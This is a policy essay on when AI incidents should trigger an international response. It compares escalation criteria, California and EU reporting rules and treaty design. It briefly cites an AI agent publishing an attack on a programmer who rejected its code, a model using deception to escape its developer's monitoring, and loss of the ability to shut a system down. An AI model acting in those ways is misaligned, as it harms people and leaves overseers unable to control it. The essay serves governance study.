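The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 for more than two days, until after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments responded to this delay by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Its trigger has three parts: an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, the material has crossed or may cross a border, and the release could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must then immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the agency, the countries at risk. The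 duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 tsunami. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no state gave notice of one. Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply, because the amounts that reached Europe were harmless. The convention has no numerical threshold, and the state that has the accident is the first to judge its significance.

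Both sets of rules cover harm that is only likely or possible. A government that hides an event also risks exposure, because fallout drifts over foreign detectors and infected travellers turn up in foreign hospitals. An AI agreement would often lack this advantage, since a stolen or malfunctioning model may leave no trace abroad until somebody uses it to do damage.

### Eight criteria for AI incidents

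Gomez and colleagues have turned these precedents into a procedure for AI. They compared rules from fields including health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, collected 27 candidate considerations and reduced them to eight criteria. They aim to call for international action only where a national response alone would be insufficient. The short workshop paper and the longer preprint, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, differ on some important points.

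An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident requires international coordination. "Alert" means other countries or developers should receive information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is necessary.

1. **Cause.** Did an AI system play a causal part? The assessor records high, medium or low confidence. A doubtful case stays open while investigators look for more evidence.
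2. **Scope.** Does an exclusion, such as one for military systems, remove the incident from consideration?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the copies are contained? Has the developer lost its confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? One yes means escalate at once, with or without proof of harm.
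4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar products or users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If so, the assessor treats the incidents as a cluster and adds up the harm.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognised category, such as physical injury, financial loss or loss of privacy? Does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
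6. **Spread.** Has the incident harmed people in two or more jurisdictions? If not, is it still spreading across borders? Spread leads to escalation if another country must act to contain it or if the harm is irreversible, and otherwise to an alert.
7. **Irreversible damage.** Has the incident stopped but left permanent damage in one country that affects others? A corrupted set of financial records on which foreign markets depend would qualify.
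8. **Near miss.** Did the world narrowly avoid level 4 or 5 harm, through a failure that could recur in other developers' systems or other countries? If so, the result is an alert.

An incident that gets through the whole list without a result is discarded.

The two versions differ on the fifth criterion. In the longer one, severe harm is enough for escalation, while the shorter one also requires the harm to spread across borders. If an AI controller caused an explosion that killed thirty workers at a chemical plant, through a fault found only at that plant, only the longer version would make this an international matter. The shorter version is closer to the stated aim, since the plant's own government can handle the accident.

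The assessment of permanence covers four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the institutions or public trust that it damaged. The assessor gives each stage a value *D* from 0 (full recovery is possible) to 1 (no recovery is possible). If the responsible party cannot regain control, *D* is 1 for that stage and every later one. Nobody knows these values on the first day, so the assessor starts with the worst value consistent with the first reports and revises it later. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when an action may do irreversible damage and its effects are uncertain, keeping options open until better information arrives has value. An official can correct the mistake of treating a recoverable incident as permanent, but may lose the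 chance to contain a permanent incident by wrongly dismissing it.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, escalating five, classifying two as alerts and discarding three. They then changed details of each incident to see whether the result would differ.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state use its coding agent to spy on organisations in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
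| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexual images of real people without consent | Escalate | Cluster of harms in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss: researchers reported the flaw within hours |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm around the world | Escalate | Cluster of harms, including deaths |
| An AI agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Minor harm, but a dangerous failure if it became common |
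| Indian police stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No established role for AI |
| Israel's military uses AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI does not warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | No established causal role for AI |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm from a cluster of incidents |
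| A Russian-linked network plants false stories for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Severe, lasting harm across borders |

The ricin case failed the first criterion. Police in Gujarat made arrests in November 2025 and seized ingredients for the poison, but the accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. If a chatbot had given him expert help, the immediate trigger would have applied even though the police stopped the plot. Indian investigators and the chatbot's developer would hold the relevant evidence, but neither is likely to share it. "Discard" therefore seems too final. Under the criteria, doubtful cases should stay open, and Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a separate "hold for investigation" result.

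The military case was probably the gravest of the ten. Journalists reported that Israeli systems had marked 37,000 people as potential targets and that officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each one. The Israeli military disputes this account. The procedure excluded the case at the second criterion without assessing its severity, so the result doesn't indicate how serious the harm was. Here too the two versions are hard to reconcile: according to the longer one, no domain is excluded, while in the shorter one the procedure defers to exclusions in existing law. Gomez and colleagues suggest at least recording such cases and referring them elsewhere. An exclusion of this kind may be necessary to get military powers to join an agreement.

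The versions also give different reasons for two of the escalations. According to the shorter paper, the espionage case triggered immediate escalation. The longer paper's appendix says that the case escalated because of its severity, and that none of the immediate triggers applied because Anthropic kept control of its model throughout. For the Grok images, the shorter paper attributes the escalation to the severity test. The appendix rates the combined harm at level 3, too low to pass that test, and attributes the escalation to the number of countries affected. By the appendix's reasoning, the same images confined to one country would not have counted as severe. The severity scale has no good measure of humiliation or distress, and it makes no adjustment for victims who are children.

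The test is better at exposing blind spots than at showing that the procedure works. Its designers chose and scored the incidents themselves. Nearly all the cases were already notorious, so the results don't show how often the criteria would escalate something trivial. If the appendix is right, none of the ten original cases met the immediate triggers, which are the most novel part of the procedure.

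### Thresholds in European and Californian law

Existing laws use quite different thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, providers generally have to report only when one of the harms in the definition of a serious incident occurs. Providers of high-risk systems will have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and longer for most other incidents. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model.

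California's SB 53 is often associated with two figures: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues present these as the law's severity thresholds. The figures are correct, but the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses them to define a "catastrophic risk", which is only one element of the reporting duty. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

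- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

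One injured person can therefore be enough. The shorter paper also lists property damage among the outcomes that make a theft of weights reportable, but the statute's reporting provisions mention only death and bodily injury.

The emphasis on actual harm was a political choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final vote, lists several changes that answered opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Reports normally go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government and state agencies. The statute does not provide for sharing them with other countries, so even a timely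 report may not lead to an international response.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures and attacks at banks and other financial firms. A firm assesses an incident by how many clients it affects, how long it lasts, how many countries it reaches, what data it destroys or exposes, how critical the service is and how much money it costs. The thresholds include more than 10% of clients or 100,000 of them, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and costs above €100,000. Firms must also combine incidents that recur within six months and share a root cause. A bank can check most of these numbers within a day because it has a list of its customers and a record of its losses, but an AI developer often does not know what happened to the people its model affected.

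### What these triggers miss

The developer is often the first to see the danger, but Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a company that detects a theft of weights or a request for help with a weapon is unlikely to learn what happens afterwards. If a rule requires reporting only after harm is confirmed, the company that has to report may never receive that confirmation. Of the four Californian categories, only the one on deception applies without confirmed harm.

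Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a company's own threshold determined whether it warned the police. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account for violent activity but did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent risk. The case is an imperfect argument for early triggers, because they would also send the police reports about many people who write violent things but never hurt anyone.

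Judging each event on its own also misses harm that adds up across many events. At the peak of the Grok incident, users were producing about 6,700 sexual images an hour. An assessor who looked at one image would find a victim with a serious grievance but nothing that called for international action. Unlike DORA, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a rule for adding up smaller incidents.

Incidents can be added up only if somebody notices that they are connected. A single developer can recognise that two failures came from the same model, but only a body with data from several companies can see the same behaviour in different models. The Russian influence campaign was even harder to recognise, because three of the four incidents in the cluster left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. A French government agency, investigative journalists and the media-rating company NewsGuard pieced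 the campaign together, in some cases years after the events. By then the windows of 30 to 90 days had closed, and the criteria don't provide for reopening them. The root-cause categories also cover shared technology and similar uses, but not a shared adversary, which is what connected these incidents.

Some legal terms are too vague to apply under time pressure. To apply the fundamental-rights part of the AI Act's definition, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is easier to understand, but a developer cannot measure it from a chat log. Gomez and colleagues recommend that lawyers and engineers agree in advance on measurable substitutes for such terms.

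Numeric thresholds also miss some harms. A cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes many of them psychological harm may fall far below California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the categories with no minimum number of victims require death or bodily injury. DORA's approach of combining several moderate thresholds would catch more such cases, but someone would first have to decide what to count.

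### Standing harms

Standing harms fit none of these rules, because no single event starts them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, more than half a million people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. It is not clear from that figure how many of them ChatGPT made worse. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and mild potential in about one in 50 to 70. The moderate and severe forms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic measured only the potential for harm, and could not follow the users to see what they did.

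The criterion on spread does not work here. A chatbot available worldwide is always crossing borders, so the trigger would either stay on permanently, and officials would learn to ignore it, or never come on. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance. Banks lose money to fraud every day and do not treat each loss as an emergency. They monitor the total and raise the alarm when it exceeds a limit, or tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm.

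Developers would first have to use the same categories. OpenAI's signs of mental illness and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but nobody can add the figures together or use them to compare the companies' products. Developers would then have to publish regular measurements instead of occasional studies. Regulators could then set the tolerances.

Setting a tolerance means treating harm below the limit as normal, which is uncomfortable. If regulators took the present level as their baseline, half a million people in distress would not trigger any action. A test for sudden spikes could also miss a slow increase, so the rule would need a fixed ceiling too. Developers now in effect set their own tolerances, without having to defend them to anyone.

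It would be difficult to show that such a harm requires an international response. OpenAI's figure is a worldwide total with no breakdown by country, and the confirmed deaths and hospital admissions are known mostly from American reports. The main incident databases rely on English-language media, which makes harm in non-English-speaking countries easier to overlook. Regular figures for each country would give other governments evidence to act on, even if only to ask the developer for an explanation.

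### Stolen weights with no known victim

To see how far the triggers diverge, suppose intruders copy the weights of a developer's most capable model on a Friday night. On Monday the developer finds the transfer in its logs, but it cannot tell who took the weights or where they are, and it knows of no misuse. The health and nuclear rules do not cover AI, but their tests are easy to apply by analogy.

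| Trigger | Does the theft meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No death or bodily injury |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | None of the listed harms, unless the theft itself is serious harm to property |
| EU Code of Practice | Perhaps, for signatories | Weight theft has a five-day deadline, but within a system for reporting "serious incidents" |
| EU financial-sector rules (DORA) | No | They apply to financial firms |
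| Health regulations, by analogy | Yes | The event is unusual and could easily spread abroad, which makes two yes answers |
| Nuclear convention, by analogy | Probably | Something dangerous has escaped and may cross a border, but the home state judges its significance |
| The eight criteria | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Immediate trigger: theft without confirmed containment |

California's 24-hour deadline does not help, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If the thieves used the model six months later to attack a hospital and a patient died, the theft would become reportable once the developer discovered the connection, which it might never do. By then the thieves could have made any number of copies of the model.

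Notification is harder to secure here than under the health and nuclear rules, where the state assesses the event and then notifies others. The home state may not know about a theft until the developer reports it, so an international duty to notify would not work unless domestic law required the company to tell the state. The eight criteria also depend on the developer's honesty about its own product. The immediate trigger applies only if the model, without its safeguards, would significantly increase the risk of misuse. The theft changes little if anyone can already download an equally capable model. A company that had lost its most valuable asset would have an obvious motive to claim that such a model was available even when it wasn't.

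### The price of a false alarm

Gomez and colleagues support acting before harm is confirmed under three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. The theft clearly meets the last condition, and probably the first. It is much less certain to meet the second, because the thief may be a terrorist, but may also be a competitor who wants to copy the model or a foreign intelligence agency that will keep it locked away.

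A warning can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the damage that early action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting early is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose early action would prevent $1 billion of damage. If a mistaken notification wastes $100,000 of officials' time, notifying is worthwhile at any probability above about one in 10,000. If the response is to shut down a widely used model, and a mistaken shutdown costs $1 billion, the probability has to be above one half. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds would still be far apart if the figures changed a lot.

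The calculation treats each alarm as separate, which makes early triggers look better than they are. Officials who receive thousands of false warnings for every real one will stop reading them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence could cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the whole process. Critics accused the WHO of exaggeration when the 2009 influenza pandemic proved milder than many had feared. Critics also said it waited too long in 2014, when it declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak.

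A short list of events that always require notification would limit the number of alarms. Thefts of model weights from leading developers should be rare enough for officials to examine each one. "Expert-level assistance" with a weapon is much less suitable for the list, because students and researchers have legitimate reasons to ask chatbots about dangerous chemicals and diseases, and a cautious developer might report many of these conversations. This trigger would need a narrower definition, perhaps one that also required signs of intent to cause harm.

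Reporting in stages would also help. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that have. Organisations in sectors such as energy and health must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The early warning can be short and partly wrong. A developer that suspected its model weights had leaked could warn its home state, then withdraw the warning two days later if it found that an employee had made an authorised backup.

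Developers will be slower to report if every warning brings a fine or a fall in the share price, just as governments have reason to hesitate after South Africa's experience with Omicron. Developers may even stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. Civil aviation deals with this by investigating accidents and serious near misses separately from questions of blame. AI regulators could similarly promise not to use an early warning as evidence against the company that sent it, though they would need the power to punish a company that hid a theft.

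The criteria do not connect "escalate" to any particular response, so it could mean anything from a telephone call to a worldwide restriction. The health regulations avoid this problem by separating the test for notification from the decision about whether there is an emergency. For AI, the suspected theft of a dangerous model's weights would justify notification and an offer of help (steps 1 and 2). Restricting a system or a company (step 4) would require evidence about who holds the weights, what the model can do without its safeguards, and whether the restriction would reach the stolen copies.

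## How minimal and thicker agreements limit the response

An AI incident that meets a trigger calls for an international response, but the strength of that response depends on what else governments have agreed. A minimal agreement holds that a few listed harms are unacceptable and attaches few duties to them. A thicker one settles more, which can mean any of four things:

- it covers more harms, such as election manipulation as well as help with nerve gas
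- it imposes heavier duties, such as restricting a company instead of only notifying other states
- its parties share their reasons for condemning the harm
- it names a decision-maker, who rules on whether an event meets the trigger and what should follow

An agreement can be thick in one of these respects and thin in the others. NATO's founding treaty covers one harm, an armed attack on a member, and obliges every ally to help, but each ally need only take "such action as it deems necessary". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers dozens of harms but gives nobody the power to enforce it. The UN Charter lets the Security Council impose sanctions on a state or authorise force against it, but doesn't define the "threat to the peace" that would justify either measure.

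Listing more harms in an agreement makes it cover more incidents but does not strengthen members' response to them. Heavier duties raise the level of response that members can expect from one another. Under a minimal agreement, a state can still go further by itself, as the EU did when it banned certain image generators, but the other members do not have to follow, and the developer can keep selling in their countries.

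Governments have little need for a shared decision-maker for notification, because a home state that is unsure can send a warning and correct it later. They need one much more when they consider restricting a company together. If ten governments read the same logs and only four conclude that a developer has lost control of its model, the developer will face restrictions in four countries and carry on in the other six. Governments can avoid this by choosing a decision-maker in advance, but they must then accept that it may rule against one of their own companies.

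Shared reasons are the easiest of the four to do without, at least in cases the drafters foresaw, but they become important when a new case arises.

### Condemning the same harm for different reasons

Suppose two governments agree that no AI agent may disable a hospital's equipment. One condemns such attacks because patients may die, and the other because foreigners have interfered on its territory. When a foreign agent shuts down an intensive care ward, both demand a response without needing to know each other's reasons.

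Suppose two governments have agreed to the ban, and a foreign agent then enters a hospital's network without permission and repairs a dangerous flaw. The second government is outraged, while the first sees little to complain about. Later the second government uses an agent to shut down a clinic on its own territory that treats rebels. The first government wants a response, but the second calls the matter internal. The ban's wording covers the shutdown and not the repair, but that won't end the dispute, because the second government never meant to let outsiders judge what it does at home.

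The political philosopher Michael Walzer would have expected both the initial agreement and the quarrel. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls pictures of marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Although he knew little about Czech politics, he understood at once that they wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. Walzer calls this shared core of prohibitions thin morality. Thick morality is the full account of how to live that each society has worked out in its own language and history. He thinks societies start with thick moralities rather than building them from the thin core, and that the overlap becomes visible in a crisis.

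Thin morality can be strongly felt, but it gives little guidance. Walzer could join the marchers in spirit, but he would have had no special standing in their later arguments about how to run a health service. Governments might condemn the attack on the intensive care ward within hours, then disagree for years about who should pay for the damage and how much freedom developers should keep. Walzer also thought that only violations of the thin core could justify sending soldiers across a border. On that view, only the few AI harms that violate this core could support the most severe responses.

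John Rawls asked how long an agreement will last when people have different reasons for accepting it. His *Political Liberalism* (1993) describes an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each group for its own moral reasons. He contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. His typical example is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims.

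The two kinds of agreement can have the same text, and the difference appears only when the balance of power shifts. A state that opposes attacks on hospitals only because it fears retaliation has less reason to keep its promise once it has the best cyber defences, while a state that opposes them on principle has as much reason as before. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could deepen with time, as religious toleration did in Europe after the wars between Catholics and Protestants, but he was writing about citizens of one democracy, who share institutions that states lack.

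The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in how people decide particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept it without settling the general theory behind it. They may share an abstract principle but not its applications, as when people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. They may share a moderately general rule, such as that a government may restrict speech only if it poses a clear and present danger, but disagree about its foundation and the cases it covers. They can also agree on how a particular case should end, and on a modest reason for that, while disagreeing about everything deeper. For example, people who agree to protect a rare species may care about nature for its own sake, the stability of ecosystems or future medicines.

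Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on abstract principles, while Sunstein stresses the reverse. Sunstein recommends that judges agree on particular cases partly because the losing side then loses only a decision, without having its whole outlook rejected. Similarly, a state might accept a restriction on one of its companies more easily if the reason given is that the company's AI agent shut down a hospital ward than if the restriction is presented as a judgment on the state's approach to technology.

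By contrast, almost every government could sign a statement that AI must not endanger essential services, but the statement would not settle the repair case or the clinic case. Sunstein observes that legislators often agree on words such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety" and leave the real decisions to officials who had no part in the bargain. "Meaningful uplift" to a weapon-maker is another such phrase. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) explains that agreement on abstractions like freedom of speech is crucial to making constitutions. But constitutions usually come with courts that decide what the abstractions mean. An AI agreement with abstract wording and no decision-maker would leave each government to interpret it for itself.

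Agreement on cases has problems too. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines for punishing federal crimes, could not agree on how to rank crimes by gravity and lacked evidence about which sentences deter crime. They gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. An international body that had to compare a stolen model with a power cut would face the same difficulty, with hardly any past practice to average. Past practice may also be a bad guide. Sunstein admits that the commission may have built old ignorance or prejudice into its rules.

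*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy, but to disagreements among experts rather than governments. Some experts worry about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about future systems that people may be unable to control. Both groups could support the same measures against AI disinformation, the first to protect public debate now and the second to keep society able to deal with later dangers. Stix and Maas think this approach suits disagreements that look intractable when action is urgent, though they acknowledge that some people will dispute both the intractability and the urgency.

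Stix and Maas also identify three weaknesses of minimal agreements. Because the parties have not examined their underlying disagreement, they may not know which future question will divide them, and the agreement can break without warning. A quick agreement on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led everybody to a better one. Finally, careless drafters may settle on a vague value such as "responsible AI development", which Stix and Maas argue discourages debate about principles and still gives nobody anything definite to do. They recommend tying the agreement to a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

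Even a concrete rule would leave states with unforeseen cases. The two governments in the hospital example could have reduced the damage by agreeing that, by default, members who disagree about whether the ban covers an event will notify one another and share information, but take no stronger step until they have discussed it. This would have kept them talking about the uninvited repair, but done little for the patients in the clinic.

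### Wide membership and demanding duties

Governments that want more than notification have to ask more of each member. In the early 1990s, many scholars of international law were optimistic that states would comply. They found that states mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment, and that breaches usually come from ambiguous wording or a lack of administrative capacity. They concluded that help and discussion improve compliance more than sanctions do.

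Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a high rate of compliance may show only that states chose easy treaties. They compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that those orchestras switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how much it changes states' behaviour from what they would have done if they had not signed it.

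A simple tariff model illustrates why deeper agreements need longer punishment to enforce them. Two countries would each charge a tariff of 100% if they did not cooperate, but they can agree to cut their tariffs equally. A country that cheats gains for one period, after which the other retaliates with high tariffs for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to support a cut of 5%, but with the figures chosen for the model, even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

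The history of arms control and trade gives this some support. The SALT II agreement would have let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, roughly what both were planning anyway. In trade, governments both made deeper cuts and strengthened enforcement in the 1990s. A government accused of breaking the old rules could block a ruling against itself, whereas a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling takes effect unless the members unanimously reject it. But Downs and colleagues concede that some agreements with weak enforcement were deep, including the treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles around the end of the Cold War. They suspect these were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline. Every estimate of depth is partly guesswork, because nobody can observe what a state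 would have done without a treaty.

If they are right, the fact that governments always kept a promise to notify others of AI incidents would be weak evidence that they would keep a promise to restrict a company. OpenAI and Anthropic already notified the European Commission of incidents in July 2026, so a similar duty might change little. A home state that has to restrict one of its most valuable companies gives up tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage. Other members would need a way to make it lose more by refusing, for example by closing their markets to the company.

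Demanding duties may also keep states from joining. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would either require little of many states or a lot of a few, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. A state that stays outside a pollution agreement still benefits from the cleaner air, and the more the members achieve, the more it saves by leaving the work to them. There is no world government to make it join. According to *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a few countries can achieve a great deal together, though success isn't assured. Cooperation among a great many countries lasts only if the gains from it are small. The study's example of success is the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had four members.

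Only a few countries are home to leading AI developers, which makes AI similar to the fur seal case in one respect. Those countries could agree on demanding rules without waiting for 190 others. But an incident may harm states outside the agreement, and they would have no say.

Broad, modest agreements have defenders, including Barrett himself. In 2002 he showed that, under somewhat weaker assumptions about how rationally they behave, states often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that only some join.

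*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, a 1998 paper by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, argues for starting with the most committed states and admitting others later, so that reluctant states cannot weaken the rules at the outset. Gilligan (2004) disputes this reading of history. The founders of the postwar trade and monetary systems wanted wide membership from the beginning. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and the trade system admitted India in 1948 although its economy was among the most protectionist in the world. Gilligan argues that the trade-off between wide membership and strong rules depends on requiring every member to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different levels of obligation, reluctant states need not weaken the commitments of the others.

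A wide agreement can still become less effective as it gains members. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, compared trade flows between countries under GATT and its successor, the WTO, and found that both did less to promote trade between members as membership grew. This suggests that a founding group should expect new members to change what the agreement can achieve. It doesn't refute Gilligan, whose argument concerns how agreements can be designed.

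### Ten states or seven

A simple invented example shows how membership and duties combine. Imagine a world with ten leading developers, and score each agreement like this:

effect = highest agreed response step × share of leading developers under members' authority

Ten states agree to share information and help one another (step 2), and between them they have authority over all ten developers. Their score is 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. Seven states agree to restrict dangerous systems jointly (step 4), but they have authority over only three of the ten developers. Their score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the wider, more modest agreement scores higher.

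The ranking reverses when the seven states have authority over more than half of the developers, because at exactly half their agreement comes to 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, the same as the wide one. The last column of the table covers the case where the seven keep their stricter agreement and also belong to the wide one. Their developers then count at step 4 and the rest at step 2.

| Developers under the seven states' authority | Wide agreement alone | Strict agreement alone | Both together |
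|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 of 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The score depends on how many developers the member states have authority over, not on how many states join. If a home state with three developers joined the original seven, their score would double from 1.2 to 2.4. Knowing this, the newcomer could demand weaker duties in return. If it got the highest step reduced from 4 to 3, the score would be 1.8, and the wide agreement would again score higher. Having both agreements gives the best result in every row, which fits Gilligan's point about different levels of duty. This result assumes that the states outside the strict agreement stay in the wide one, even though the seven might use shared information to restrict those states' companies.

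The model leaves out many things, some of which could change the ranking. The step numbers are only labels, so step 4 may not be worth exactly twice as much as step 2. If joint restriction were worth five times as much as information-sharing, the seven states would rank higher with any share of the developers above 20%, including their original 30%.

The share of developers an agreement covers is a better measure for some harms than for others. Each additional developer that reports its incidents adds useful information. But a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so an agreement that covers nine developers out of ten may achieve little. This measure also leaves out the influence states have through their markets. Seven states with many rich consumers can restrict a foreign developer's sales without having authority over the developer.

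The most serious omission is compliance. The score counts the strongest step that members have promised, whether or not they will take it. Suppose they always share information as agreed, but carry out a promised restriction only half the time because the home state protects its company. The strict agreement's average score is then halved, to 0.6 in the original case. Even if it covered all ten developers, it would only tie with the wide agreement.

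### The Responsibility to Protect

States have already tried combining a short list of harms with permission for strong action. After the massacres in Rwanda and Srebrenica in the 1990s, Canada set up an international commission to study when outsiders should intervene to save people from their own government or from its collapse. Its 2001 report proposed a "responsibility to protect". The commission's grounds for military intervention were fairly broad and could include a natural disaster with great loss of life if the state was unwilling or unable to cope.

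At the UN's World Summit in 2005, governments accepted a narrower version. It covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Each state has the responsibility to protect its own population from these crimes, and other states should help it. Governments also declared themselves prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, case by case, if a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its population.

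The agreement is therefore thin in most respects. It covers few harms, sets no threshold for manifest failure and does not require the Council to act in any given case. It does name the Council as the decision-maker, which is one reason states wary of intervention could accept it. Russia and China could veto any use of force, as could the United States, Britain and France.

The short list faced a hard test in May 2008, when Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar and the military government obstructed foreign aid. Bernard Kouchner, France's foreign minister, suggested invoking the Responsibility to Protect to deliver aid without the government's consent. China and others objected, and UN officials said that the norm did not cover natural disasters. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, argued that extending it to disasters, climate change or HIV/AIDS would undermine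 the 2005 agreement. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission, suggested that deliberately denying aid to so many people might itself be a crime against humanity, which the norm did cover.

About three weeks after the storm, Ban persuaded Myanmar's ruler to admit foreign relief workers, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Myanmar belonged, coordinated the aid. People probably died because of the delay. But delivering aid by force might also have failed, and it would have alarmed governments that had accepted the norm on the understanding that it covered only four crimes.

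An AI agreement with a short list would exclude grave harms in the same way. Suppose a faulty foreign AI system cuts off food aid to a million people, and their government refuses help because it doesn't want to admit the mistake. Far more people might die than in many attacks on infrastructure, but a list limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would not cover those deaths. Negotiators could add the harm to the list, but they might lose members. They could also work for the government's consent, as Ban did. An agreement on assistance that doesn't depend on the list would be useful for that.

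The 2011 intervention in Libya tested the permission for strong action. In March, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. The Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Air strikes stopped the advance within days. The NATO-led campaign then continued for seven months, until rebels had overthrown the government and killed Gaddafi.

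Russia, China and several other governments said that NATO had been given permission to protect civilians and had used it to change Libya's regime. NATO's members answered that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi's forces kept attacking them. The critics had some grounds for their complaint, since the American, British and French leaders had jointly written in April 2011 that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the limited operation had drifted into a policy of regime change.

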